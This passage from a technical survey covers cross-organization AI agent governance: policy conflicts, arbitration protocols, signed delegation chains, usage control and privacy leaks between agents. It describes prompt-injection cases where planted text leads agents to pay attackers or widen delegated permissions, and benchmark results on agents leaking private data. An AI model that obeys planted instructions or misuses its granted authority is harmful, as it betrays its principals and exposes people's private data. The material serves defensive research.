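Part of the fall in completed tasks was intended, because OBPE was supposed to deny or defer 12 of the 71 requests. But agents also completed only 71.7% of the tasks in which OBPE was supposed to trim the data or the request. They completed 90% of the tasks that it was supposed to leave alone, but there were only five of these, so the test is weak evidence of how often OBPE would interfere with ordinary work. In both remaining failures, the agent worked out a hidden email address from a visible name and the usual address format. Rules about single fields don't prevent this kind of leak.

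OBPE can't correct a ceiling that the owner has set too high. It also assumes that each data source has one party responsible for its policy. If the laboratories made a dataset together, they would have to choose that party or require permission from both.

### Two conflicts that deny-overrides can't resolve

Suppose Eastbay has promised Northshore to delete the glider's raw readings within 30 days of the survey's end, but Eastbay's funder requires it to keep all raw data for five years. On day 30, Eastbay's agent tries to delete the readings. One rule permits the deletion and the other denies it, so under deny-overrides the readings are kept. The software can resolve the conflict between the rules this way, but Eastbay still breaks its promise to Northshore the next day.

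The verdict also depends on wording. If the laboratories had written their term as a ban on storing the readings after 30 days, and the funder had written its term as a duty to store them, deny-overrides would forbid storage and Eastbay would breach the funder's rule instead.

A consistency check can find this problem before the survey begins, because the duty to delete after 30 days overlaps with the ban on deleting before five years. KONT has no built-in treatment of time, so somebody has to write the two periods as conditions. Both norms also have to refer to the same act. If one uses "delete" and the other uses "keep", somebody has to specify that Eastbay can't do both. Once the conflict is known, Northshore can release Eastbay from its promise, or the funder can grant an exception.

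In the second conflict, each laboratory will release its data only after the other has:

```
Northshore releases its readings   IF  Eastbay has released its records
Eastbay releases its records       IF  Northshore has released its readings
```

At the start, neither has released anything, so neither condition holds and the default denies both releases. Neither deny-overrides nor permit-overrides would help, because no rule permits anything yet, so there is no disagreement to settle.

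The checks for consistency and compliance don't reveal this problem. No norm forbids what another requires, and no laboratory breaks its promise to release data in return, because that promise never comes into force. Nicol and colleagues therefore also want combined policies to be *live*, so that parties can obtain the privileges they should have.

KONT can test for this by tracing each permission back to something a party can do. Kafalı and colleagues give the example of a doctor who may read a patient's record once the patient consents. The rule works in ordinary practice, but not when the patient is unconscious in an emergency. For the two laboratories, the trace would loop without reaching a step that either could take first.

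Under the rules, either both laboratories release their data or neither does. Software that starts from what has already happened will always end with neither releasing. For both to release, one laboratory has to go first, or both have to use an intermediary that holds the two datasets and releases them together, as the edit automaton does in the swap that Ligatti and colleagues made possible.

### Agreement, arbitration rules and arbiters

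Qian, Fang and Li (2026), in *MPAC*, describe a protocol for agents whose principals have no authority over one another. The principals can settle a conflict by agreeing on a solution, by applying an arbitration rule they accepted beforehand, or by turning to an arbiter they all accept. MPAC gives them a standard set of messages for doing this:

1. The agents join a session run by a *coordinator*, a program that keeps their messages in order. The session's rules determine who may be an arbiter, so an agent can't appoint itself.
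2. Each agent announces what it plans to do and which resources it will use.
3. If two plans involve the same resource, the coordinator sends a conflict report to the agents concerned.
4. The agents accept or dispute the report and explain their positions. An owner or arbiter can then settle the conflict. If nobody does, a participant can refer it to a named arbiter.
5. If time runs out, the coordinator freezes the contested resources and rejects any new changes to them.

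Qian and colleagues ran seven demonstrations. In one, two agents planned to edit the same two files, one to fix a security flaw and the other to remove duplicated code. Both said the security fix should go first. In another, a father's agent called for camping on a night when the mother's agent called for a hotel, and the family's agents settled on a hotel that night and camping the next. In a third, two agents argued over a conflict until an arbiter, also a language model, made a binding decision.

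The demonstrations show that the messages work, but not how well they work between rivals who lie about their plans. The software also passed 223 automated tests, including 66 that checked whether its rules could be bypassed, for example by declaring a conflict settled without the authority to do so.

In the only speed test, which was run once, three agents reviewed related parts of a program. They took 131.8 seconds when they worked in turn with human mediation, and 27.4 seconds with MPAC. Much of the time saved came from letting the agents work at the same time, which other methods could also do.

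All participants have to trust the coordinator, and if it fails, they can't safely make changes. Qian and colleagues have not formally verified the protocol. Their coordinator detects conflicts by comparing the resources that agents declare, so it would miss both of the laboratories' problems. It would miss the conflict over the raw readings because only Eastbay's agent plans to touch them and the funder has no agent in the session. It would miss the problem with the data exchange because each laboratory plans to release a different dataset.

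MPAC lets developers choose how a coordinator detects conflicts, so a coordinator with a better method could report both problems. But if nobody settled the conflict over the readings in time, the freeze would stop Eastbay from deleting them, just as deny-overrides does. An arbiter appointed by the two laboratories could excuse Eastbay from its promise to Northshore, but could not lift the funder's rule unless the funder had also accepted that arbiter.

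## How can one organization verify what another's agent may do?

Northshore's glider policy requires a requesting agent to act for Eastbay's survey staff, but Northshore can't tell from a plain A2A message whether the agent does. Northshore needs evidence from Eastbay that it can check when the request arrives.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, list three things that a receiving service should be able to verify:

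1. It is dealing with an AI agent.
2. The agent is acting for a specific person.
3. The agent has permission for the actions it requests.

Identifying an agent is difficult when it logs in as its user. According to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), people commonly give their passwords to agents, and a service may then be unable to tell the agent from the person. Separate credentials for agents avoid this problem only if owners use them.

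Checking whom an agent represents matters when two agents have not dealt with each other before. In one of South and colleagues' examples, a hospital's agent submits treatment details to an insurer's agent. If the insurer can't make this check, an impostor can submit false claims.

The third fails when the limits are only in the agent's prompt, where the service can't access them. South and colleagues describe a physician's agent that can read text but not process video. It logs in with ordinary credentials, skips a specialist's video assessment and recommends a diagnosis. If the credentials had listed the agent's limitations, the portal could have requested human review of the video.

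### The confused deputy

An agent can also use its own authority on behalf of somebody who lacks it. Norm Hardy named this problem the *confused deputy* in 1988. In his example, a compiler (a program that translates other programs) was allowed to write to a directory that also contained billing records. A user told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file. The user was not allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so it overwrote the records.

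Northshore's agent could make the same mistake. Suppose it can read every file in the laboratory, and Eastbay's agent asks it for "calibration notes" but gives the name of an unpublished paper. The file server receives a request from Northshore's own agent and permits it.

The classic remedy is a *capability*, an unforgeable token that stands for one permission. Eastbay's agent would send its token with the request, and Northshore's agent would show that token to the file server instead of using its own login. The token doesn't cover the unpublished paper, so the server would refuse.

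Capabilities help less when planted text misleads the agent that holds them. In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) give the example of a transaction record that contains instructions to pay an attacker. The agent may hold a valid payment token, so the token alone wouldn't prevent the transfer. AgentCap therefore also checks where the recipient's name came from, much as FORGE does.

### Requests that carry their own proof

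The idea of sending proof along with a request comes from trust management, the approach behind the role statements that let software check who could one day steer the glider. Matt Blaze, Joan Feigenbaum and Jack Lacy introduced the term in 1996 with their PolicyMaker system. Older systems first identified who had signed a request and then looked up what that person could do. PolicyMaker instead checked whether the signed statements, together with the recipient's own policy, proved that the request was allowed.

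The service therefore doesn't need an account for every stranger. Northshore can sign a statement that Eastbay's key may reserve the glider, and Eastbay can sign another that passes this right to its agent's key. PolicyMaker allowed such statements to be small programs. Its successor, KeyNote, defined a fixed, simpler language for writing them.

SPKI, a standard from the same period, shows most clearly how two statements combine. Each has an issuer, a subject who receives the right, a yes-or-no field for whether the subject may pass it on, the permitted actions, and a period of validity. Two statements reduce to one:

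```
(issuer 1, subject 1, yes,    actions 1, period 1)
(issuer 2, subject 2, answer, actions 2, period 2)

  give, if subject 1 = issuer 2:

(issuer 1, subject 2, answer, actions 1 ∩ actions 2, period 1 ∩ period 2)
```

Eastbay can't give its agent more authority than it received from Northshore. If Northshore lets Eastbay reserve and steer until Friday, and Eastbay lets its agent steer and publish until Saturday, the agent may only steer, and only until Friday.

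### Tokens that a holder can narrow

Most web services instead use OAuth, the standard behind buttons that connect an app to a calendar. The user approves the request, and an authorization server issues a token that lists what the app may do. MCP also uses OAuth. Prakash (2026) argues in *AIP* that OAuth doesn't suit chains of agents because only the authorization server can narrow a token. An agent that wants to give a helper less authority has to go back to that server, and each organization runs its own.

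Prakash also writes that exchanging one OAuth token for another loses the record of earlier steps, which is a little too strong. The token-exchange standard allows a token to include a list of previous actors, although services are not allowed to use that list to decide on access.

*Macaroons*, which Google researchers presented in 2014, let the holder do the narrowing. They use HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. A macaroon for the glider could develop like this:

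```
code 0 = HMAC(Northshore's secret, "glider grant 17")
code 1 = HMAC(code 0, "at most 6 hours")
code 2 = HMAC(code 1, "before Tuesday 21:00")
```

Northshore gives Eastbay the grant with code 0. Eastbay adds the two limits and passes on the text with only code 2. The next holder can add a third limit by using code 2 as the key, but can't remove the second, because that would require code 1. Northshore checks the token by recomputing every code from its secret.

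The weakness of macaroons is that anyone who checks one needs the secret, which can also be used to create new ones. If the charter company's boat had to check tokens at sea, it would have to hold the secret, and the company could use it to grant itself any permission.

*Biscuit* tokens avoid this with public-key signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of the private key can produce. A Biscuit is a series of blocks, each containing the public key for checking the next one. The holder gets the matching private key, so the holder can add a block but can't alter the earlier ones. The limits are written in Datalog, which FORGE also uses for its policies.

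### A three-step chain for the glider

Suppose Eastbay's planning agent starts a short-lived route agent to steer the glider on Tuesday evening. The route agent presents this delegation chain to Northshore's glider service:

| Step | Signed by | Given to | Actions | Most hours | Expires | Further steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Northshore | Eastbay | Reserve, steer | 12 | Friday 18:00 | 2 |
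| 2 | Eastbay | Planning agent | Reserve, steer | 6 | Tuesday 21:00 | 1 |
| 3 | Planning agent | Route agent | Steer | 2 | Tuesday 20:00 | 0 |

Attenuation requires each step to satisfy four conditions relative to the one before it:

```
new actions ⊆ old actions        new hours  ≤ old hours
new expiry  ≤ old expiry         new depth  < old depth
```

Here *depth* is the number of further steps allowed. At 18:30 on Tuesday, the route agent asks to steer for one hour. The service checks each link:

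1. Northshore's own key verifies the signature on step 1.
2. Step 1 names Eastbay's key, which verifies the signature on step 2. The actions are the same, 6 is at most 12, Tuesday is before Friday, and 1 is less than 2.
3. Step 2 names the planning agent's key, which verifies step 3. Steering is one of the two actions, 2 is at most 6, 20:00 is before 21:00, and 0 is less than 1.
4. Step 3 names the route agent's key, which verifies the request itself. A thief who copied the chain without this key couldn't use it.
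5. One hour of steering from 18:30 is within the limits of step 3, and nobody has revoked any of the steps.

The service permits the request without having heard of either agent before, and without contacting Eastbay unless it wants to check for revocation.

Suppose planted text causes the planning agent to write "8 hours" in step 3. The agent's signature is genuine, but the service rejects the chain because 8 is more than the 6 hours allowed in step 2, even though Northshore originally allowed Eastbay 12. If the planning agent instead changed step 2 to 12 hours, Eastbay's signature on that step would no longer match. If the route agent added a fourth step, the depth would fall below zero.

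A service could also apply every limit in the chain, as SPKI and macaroons do. The "8 hours" would then have no effect, because the limit of 6 would still hold. Both methods are safe, but rejecting the chain alerts Northshore that somebody tried to widen the permission.

The chain has two limitations of its own. First, it doesn't add up the hours given to different agents. The planning agent could start four route agents with 2 hours each, and every chain would pass even though the total exceeds 6, so Northshore still needs a counter. Prakash makes the same point about spending limits, which cap each token separately and don't track a running balance. Second, the depth limit can't stop the route agent from taking orders from another agent and submitting them as its own.

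### Four designs from 2026

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) and AgentCap both use signed chains. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, start from identity cards instead, and Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, keep delegations in a central graph. They differ most in where the record of authority is and in what happens between organizations:

| Design | Record of authority | Between organizations | Revocation |
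|---|---|---|---|
| AIP | A chain that the agent carries | Intended, but tested on one machine | Tokens expire within an hour |
| AgentCap | Tokens that the agent carries, plus state at a gateway | Left to future work | The gateway checks every step |
| InterSAGE | Identity cards that a registry endorses | Agents can open sessions, but can't delegate across organizations | Revoking a parent revokes its descendants |
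| Relational framework | A graph of who has delegated to whom | Requires one central trust domain | Somebody deletes the relation |

AIP comes closest to the glider chain. It uses a signed web token for a single step and a Biscuit token for longer chains, and it can carry both kinds over MCP or A2A. An organization publishes its key on its website, while a short-lived agent's identity is its public key. After finishing the work, the agent can add a signed block with the result and the cost, but by default nobody else confirms them.

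The checks are fast. Verifying a single-step token took 0.049 milliseconds with Prakash's Rust software and 0.189 with the Python version. Each further step added 340 to 380 bytes to the token. A chain with five delegations was under 2.5 kilobytes and took less than a millisecond to check. In ten runs with two agents on Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds to an average run time of 2.7 seconds. Prakash ran everything on one computer, so the figures don't include delays between organizations.

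AIP also rejected all 600 attempts in a security test, which repeated six attacks 100 times each: widening the scope, exceeding the depth limit, using an expired token, signing with the wrong key, leaving the purpose blank and altering the token. Such checks should give the same answer every time, so the test covers only six cases. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six. They missed the depth violation and the blank purpose because they have no depth limit or required purpose field, so this difference mainly confirms that AIP has those features.

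The signature on an AIP identity document is a weaker defense against forgery than Prakash suggests. Somebody who took over Eastbay's website could publish a false document with a new public key and sign it with the matching private key. Prakash expects the signature to expose the forgery because the attacker lacks Eastbay's private key, but Northshore would notice only if it had kept Eastbay's earlier public key.

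In AgentCap, a policy engine issues a token for each tool call, and a gateway checks the token before the call goes through. An agent can delegate a token only within the same session. The delegated token covers the same action and resource, has no larger a budget or longer a lifetime, and allows fewer further delegations. The gateway verifies the delegation chain from the last step back to the first, checking for revocation at each step. Checking a three-level chain took about 0.15 milliseconds.

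Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, the benchmark that FORGE also used, and on a similar one called InjecAgent:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without → with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without → with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% |
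| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 69.9% |

Without attacks, agents' task completion rate was 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points lower with AgentCap. Each benchmark condition ran only once. These are good results for protection against planted instructions, but they provide little evidence about delegation. That evidence comes from smaller scenarios, in which AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in another session.

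InterSAGE gives each agent an identity card that covers its developer, its code, its operator and the setting in which it runs. A shared registry endorses the card. When two agents meet, each signs a fresh random number to prove that it controls its card's key. The session then allows only:

```
what agent A may do  ∩  what agent B may do  ∩  what B's own policy allows A
```

Someone who steals only an operator's credential can't pass off different code as the original, because the developer signs the code separately. In AIP, by contrast, someone who steals the key used for the first step can issue tokens granting anything that key could grant.

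The intersection looks awkward for a collaboration in which each side contributes something different. If only Northshore's agent has the right to read the glider's calendar, the session excludes that right. A parent agent and its children must also belong to the same organization, so Eastbay couldn't delegate to the charter company's agent. Zou and colleagues present no performance measurements or attack tests, and leave trust between separate registries to future work.

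Ibrahim and Li don't put the permissions themselves into tokens. Their system stores each delegation as a relation in a graph and consults the graph at every request. They distinguish six types of delegation, which could look like this for the glider:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Full | The agent may do whatever the Eastbay scientist may do |
| Scoped | It may only make reservations |
| Conditional | It may act only while no oil spill response is under way |
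| Depth-bounded | It may pass its authority on once |
| Temporal | It may act until Tuesday at 21:00 |
| Group | It may act only if both laboratories' directors have approved |

The three-step chain combines scoped, temporal and depth-bounded delegation. Group delegation needs a separate component to confirm the approvals, because the graph's rules can't always count them.

Ibrahim and Li prove that the system permits an agent to use a resource only if some person may use that resource, an unbroken chain of delegations leads from that person to the agent, and the agent has an active session in the right scope. The proof doesn't show that authority shrinks at each delegation. That still requires the policy's designer to define which scopes are narrower than others.

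In the largest test, with about 786,000 relations, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds, 1.3 times as long as in the same system without agents. The mean was 2.2 times as long, so a minority of checks were much slower. These delays would be acceptable for glider bookings. A harder problem for the laboratories is that one of them, or a third party, would have to run the graph for both.

### Where the standards stand

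No finished standard covers the whole chain. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*). The proposal received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in its summary *Shaping the future of AI security*, describes the proposal's subject as agents in enterprise settings, so two independent laboratories are not its main case.

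The center has since released a summary of the comments. Its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page uses "SI" for superintelligence), still lists a draft project description as a later step and invites comments on a rolling basis. The August post began a series on agent identity, which Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) continued in October.

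In September, NIST (2026) also finalized guidelines for protecting identity and access tokens. The guidelines advise federal agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026). They cover tokens in general rather than chains of agents.

NIST's August post recommends building on existing standards. OAuth already supports short-lived tokens for a particular service, and several extensions fill gaps in it:

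- Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) ties a token to a key, so that a thief can't use the token alone.
- Rich Authorization Requests describe permissions in more detail than a fixed list of scopes. They could express "steer for up to two hours".
- Transaction Tokens carry information about the original request from one service to the next.

In early 2026, Prakash surveyed drafts for agents from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. One combined several existing standards into one model, but its authorization section still read "TODO Security". Another tied an agent's identity to its owner's, which works for two parties but not for a longer chain. A third added details about agents to signed web tokens, whose permissions a holder can't narrow without a new token.

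Prakash and NIST also describe Transaction Tokens differently. NIST says the work aims to help ensure that authority narrows as it passes along a chain. Prakash found no rule for narrowing in the draft for agents, and notes that the draft applies only within one trust domain. Both can be right, since the work may not have achieved its aim yet, but Northshore and Eastbay couldn't rely on the draft that Prakash read.

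### What is still missing

The laboratories would first need a common format for chains. An AIP service can't read an AgentCap chain, and neither system can read an InterSAGE card. Even two systems that use Biscuit may be incompatible, because Biscuit doesn't define how to find an agent's key or how to send the token over MCP or A2A. The laboratories can agree on a format, but each new partner may use a different one.

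They would also need a shared vocabulary for comparing scopes. Software can easily compare 6 hours with 12, but if Northshore grants "operate the glider" and Eastbay passes on "steer the glider", it can't tell whether the second is narrower unless somebody has defined steering as part of operating. AgentCap avoids this problem by requiring the same action and resource at every step. AIP checks whether each tool is on the previous step's list, so both sides have to use the same names. Ibrahim and Li leave each field to define which scopes are narrower than others. That is probably right, since a hospital and an ocean survey have little vocabulary in common, but somebody still has to write the definitions for ocean surveys.

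Prompt revocation is the hardest of the three to provide. One of the main advantages of signed chains is that a service can verify them without contacting Eastbay, but a service that does so won't detect that Eastbay has withdrawn permission. Suppose Eastbay dismisses an oceanographer at 10:00, when her agent has a token that expires at 10:55. If Northshore relies on expiry alone, the agent can keep using the glider for 55 minutes. With five-minute tokens, the delay is at most five minutes, but the agent has to renew its token twelve times an hour.

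Northshore could instead ask Eastbay about revocations before every request. If Eastbay's server were down, Northshore would have to choose between refusing legitimate work and accepting a token that Eastbay might have revoked. Refusing seems safer when the command would steer the glider, which can follow a default route home in the meantime. A short delay in revocation does little harm if the token only allows an agent to read last year's temperatures.

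AIP allows an organization to publish a list of revoked keys, but Prakash's software doesn't check it. AgentCap can revoke tokens automatically after repeated suspicious behavior, but only within its own system. Companies have asked for faster revocation that works more widely. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a summary of responses to a separate NIST request, lists Okta, Cloudflare and the OpenID Foundation among those calling for verifiable agent identities, limited authority and "machine-speed revocation".

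Even with all three, a valid token would show only that an agent had authority, not that its action served its principal's purpose. The route agent could use its two hours to film a shipwreck for a magazine, and every link in the chain would still be valid. AIP requires each delegation to state a purpose, but the service checks only that the field isn't blank. Prakash and Zou et al. both say their designs don't prevent agents from misusing the authority they are granted.

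Narrower grants can reduce the harm. Northshore could add the survey area to step 1 as a set of coordinates, and its glider service could then refuse to steer toward a wreck outside that area. The service still couldn't check whether an agent inside the area was taking useful measurements.

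## How can data stay under its owner's policy after it is shared?

A delegation chain can prove that Northshore's agent may read Eastbay's current records, but it doesn't control what happens to them afterwards. Once the records are on Northshore's disks, the agent can summarize them, store them in its memory or forward them to the charter company without sending Eastbay's server another request that it could refuse.

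Hilty, Basin and Pretschner, in *On Obligations*, describe this as a difference in time. Access control tests conditions about the past or present, such as whether the requester belongs to the survey. A term like "do not redistribute the data" is about the future, so Eastbay cannot be sure when it grants access that the requester will comply.

### Rules that continue during use

*Usage control* extends access control to what a recipient does with data after receiving it. In 2004, Park and Sandhu, in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, based each decision on three kinds of requirement:

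- *Authorizations* depend on attributes of the user and the data, such as membership in the survey.
- *Obligations* are things the user has to do, such as accepting the terms or supplying a log.
- *Conditions* concern the surroundings, such as the time of day or an emergency.

Software can check all three before use begins and again while it continues. Use can also change the attributes, for example by reducing an allowance. Eastbay's policy for its records could look like this:

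```
Northshore's agent may query the current records

AUTHORIZATION  Northshore is a survey member with queries left
OBLIGATION     the agent has accepted the terms and keeps sending a usage log
CONDITION      no oil spill response is under way
UPDATE         each query reduces Northshore's allowance by 1
```

Suppose the agent starts a session at 14:00 and stops sending the log at 14:20. Under usage control, the next check fails and the session ends, whereas a system that checks only at the start would let it continue. But if the agent has already copied 300 records, ending the session doesn't return those copies to Eastbay's control.

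The word "obligation" has two meanings in this research. Park and Sandhu mean something the user must do before or during use, and their core model leaves out lasting duties. Hilty and colleagues mean a commitment about the future, which would include deleting the records within 30 days.

Controlling copies, like enforcing the publication ban, requires a monitor on the recipient's machines. Park and Sandhu leave its design to others. *Mechanisms for Usage Control*, by Pretschner, Hilty and colleagues, models ways for such a monitor to enforce the rules. One monitor may not be enough. In *Decentralized Distributed Data Usage Control*, Kelbert and Pretschner give the example of a document that no more than three employees may ever read. Enforcing that limit requires counting readers across every system that holds a copy, and a central monitor would need a lot of communication to do so.

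Another approach is the *sticky policy*, which *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) describes as a set of usage constraints that travels with the data. The charter company's software would receive Eastbay's terms along with the records, but the terms would protect the records only if the software obeyed them.

### Which flows are proper?

Usage control can enforce a rule, but the parties still have to decide what the rule should be. For personal information, many researchers start from *contextual integrity*, a concept introduced in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004). On this view, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from, so privacy doesn't require secrecy. For example, a patient can tell a doctor everything without losing any privacy.

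Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow by five parameters. Suppose Northshore allows only medically fit people on its recovery boat, and Eastbay's personnel agent sends it a message about an oceanographer named Maria Costa:

| Parameter | Value in this message |
|---|---|
| Sender | Eastbay's personnel agent, for her employer |
| Recipient | Northshore's safety agent |
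| Subject | Maria Costa, as a member of the boat's crew |
| Type of information | Fit for sea duty until June 30 |
| Terms of transmission | In confidence, to decide whether she may board |

Crew members would probably expect this message. They would not expect one that contained a diagnosis, went to Northshore's press office, or let Northshore use the answer when hiring. Each of these three messages changes only one parameter. A label such as "medical, confidential" would not distinguish them from the original, because it describes the data and not the flow.

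Consent is one of many possible terms of transmission, which also include confidentiality and legal requirements. None of the five parameters covers later use, so the table lists the message's purpose under the terms of transmission. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add a parameter for later use, and she is increasingly persuaded that it may be necessary.

Agents often exchange information in ways that no custom covers yet. Nissenbaum favors established norms at first, but she judges both them and new practices by the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purpose of the setting. The purpose of Northshore's rule is safety at sea, which justifies asking whether Maria Costa is fit to sail but not why she might be unfit.

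### Three harmless facts

People can also infer a secret that nobody has told them. Nissenbaum retells a story by the legal scholar Ruth Gavison in which one guest, a priest, mentions that the first person to confess to him had admitted to a murder. Another guest then greets the priest and says he was that person.

Agents can give away secrets in the same way. Eastbay has kept Maria Costa's diagnosis out of its message to Northshore, but a visitor's agent puts one question to each of three other agents:

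```
directory agent:  badge 214 belongs to Maria Costa
travel agent:     badge 214 goes to site H4 every Tuesday and Friday
invoice agent:    site H4 is a dialysis clinic

together:         Maria Costa probably receives dialysis
```

Each answer has an ordinary use, such as delivering mail, sharing taxis or checking a bill. Any two of them together are also harmless. Without the first, the traveler's name is unknown; without the second, nothing connects Maria Costa to the clinic; and without the third, her destination is only a code.

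A separate check on each answer would permit all three. To protect her, the last agent the visitor asks has to refuse, which it can do only if it has the other two agents' answers. FORGE's provenance rules could connect the answers if all three were in one event graph. But Lahjouji and Colaco point out that when agents belong to different organizations, each organization sees only its own side of the exchange.

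### Can agents block a combined leak?

In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) used 119 scenarios to test whether agents can protect a secret that could be inferred by combining their data. Each defending agent held part of the data, and another agent questioned them one at a time. Some combinations of data revealed a secret, while others served a harmless task that the defenders should have helped with. The questioner ran on Qwen3-32B and received a correct plan in advance, so the test is close to a worst case for the defenders.

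In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of secrets protected and the second is the share of harmless tasks completed:

| Defense | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step | 31% / 69% | 34% / 66% | 71% / 64% |
| Also use a list of sensitive combinations and past questions | 30% / 64% | 39% / 74% | 92% / 64% |
| Also estimate what the questioner knows | 89% / 57% | 97% / 53% | 94% / 62% |
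| One agent votes several times | 97% / 57% | 93% / 61% | 81% / 66% |
| All defenders vote | 87% / 70% | 90% / 70% | 88% / 66% |

In both voting methods, a single vote is enough to block. Estimating what the questioner knows protected most secrets but lowered completion of harmless tasks by 2 to 13 percentage points compared with plain reasoning. Voting by all defenders instead raised completion by 1 to 4 points.

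Gemini was the only model for which group voting clearly gave the best balance between protecting secrets and completing harmless tasks, though Patil and colleagues draw that conclusion more generally. If both measures count equally, repeated votes by one agent did slightly better for Qwen, and the list with past questions did slightly better for GPT-5. No method was reliable on both measures. In the best condition, the defenders protected the secret and completed the matching harmless task in 61.8% of pairs.

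Group voting would also be hard to use between laboratories. The voters pool the questions they have received and the answers they have given, so Northshore's and Eastbay's agents would disclose theirs to each other. Every method except plain reasoning started with a list of sensitive combinations, so someone at Eastbay would have had to realize in advance that badges, trips and site codes are dangerous together.

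### Leaks that the final answer doesn't show

A team of agents can share private data internally even when its final answer reveals none. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how often this happens in 1,000 scenarios from health care, finance, law and business, using five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each scenario, one agent did the task alone, and then a coordinator and a worker did it together. A typical scenario contained 29 sensitive fields, but the task required only 3.

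| Where a field leaked | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% of runs | 27.2% of runs |
| Messages between agents | – | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | – | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

With two agents, 41.7% of runs leaked data internally but not in the final answer. An auditor who read only the final answers would miss about 60% of the runs that leaked. Half of the scenarios involved no attack, and messages leaked about as often in those as in the scenarios with an attack, so ordinary coordination seems to cause most of the leaks.

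These figures measure unnecessary sharing rather than harm. El Yagoubi and colleagues count a field as leaked if it reaches an agent that didn't need it, even one in the same system. They base this on contextual integrity, but Nissenbaum, who developed that theory, explicitly rejects equating privacy with sharing as little as possible. A hospital could reasonably let its scheduling agent and its verification agent see the same record. Their strict standard makes more sense when the second agent belongs to another organization or stores what it receives.

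Filters on the final answer don't help with internal leaks. In a separate test, one filter reduced leaks in final answers from 48% to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%. El Yagoubi and colleagues then built an interceptor that also removed unneeded fields from messages and memory. In 120 scenarios, it reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. The interceptor had a list of the fields each channel could carry. Someone would have to write that list before an ordinary deployment.

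### Newer models and shared agents

In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, in workplaces where several people share a system of agents. All the users cooperate, and each of the 265 scenarios has a solution that violates nobody's privacy. Every fact has two labels, which specify whether the task should use it and which users may see it. For instance, a patient's stability should affect the decision to discharge her from hospital.

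The agents had strong instructions to protect privacy. Averaged over the eight models, the results were:

| Arrangement | Improper facts used or passed on | Hidden facts shown to the wrong user | Necessary facts gathered | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent for everybody | 36.8% | 100% by definition | 96.0% | 71.9% |
| One agent per user, with a coordinator | 26.4% | 15.3% | 70.0% | 48.9% |
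| One agent per user, in direct contact | 19.0% | 16.3% | 56.9% | 53.4% |

Giving each user a separate agent roughly halved the improper use of facts when the agents talked directly, but also lowered the rate of correct results by 18 points. Gupta and colleagues conclude that no arrangement they tested achieved acceptable privacy. Between 79.6% and 100% of runs failed, depending on the model and arrangement.

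The failure rate is a harsh measure. One improper disclosure is enough to fail a run, and so is one missing fact, which isn't a privacy problem. People who checked the labels agreed with 86.5% of those for proper use and 80.6% of those for visibility, so some failures may rest on a debatable label. The separate violation rates are better evidence, and they are still too high for medical or personnel records. (They count a fact as leaked if it leaked in any of three runs, so the rate for a single run is lower.)

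GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a single shared agent, revealed only 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of private details attached to useful facts, such as the reason for an absence, and 42.9% of facts that looked relevant but weren't. Models seem much worse at recognizing private information when it looks useful for the task than when it is unrelated.

Two further defenses had large side effects. Adding private and shared memory to a team of GPT-5.6 Sol agents raised the share of necessary facts they gathered by 14 to 25 percentage points and reduced leaks in messages. But the memory itself exposed facts to people who shouldn't see them, raising the total exposure rate from 15–28% to 36–50%. Filters on a single agent's output reduced improper disclosures from 24.8% to about 6%, but the share of necessary facts also fell, from 97.0% to 74.6% with one filter and 77.9% with another.

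### Checking the whole route before release

*Judging Before Propagation* (Wu, Delattre and Cao, October 2026) applies contextual integrity to a task's entire plan. Suppose Eastbay's roster agent needs to know that Maria Costa has dialysis on Tuesdays and Fridays, and will then send a booking request to Northshore's agent. Giving the roster agent this fact is proper, but the fact could reach Northshore if the roster agent explains the request.

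Wu and colleagues represent the plan as a graph of the agents and the messages they expect to send. Before an agent receives a fact from memory, a language model judges the rest of the fact's possible route:

```
release the fact along the route
    if and only if
for every transfer from agent u to agent v on the route:
    the transfer is proper, given what v has already received
```

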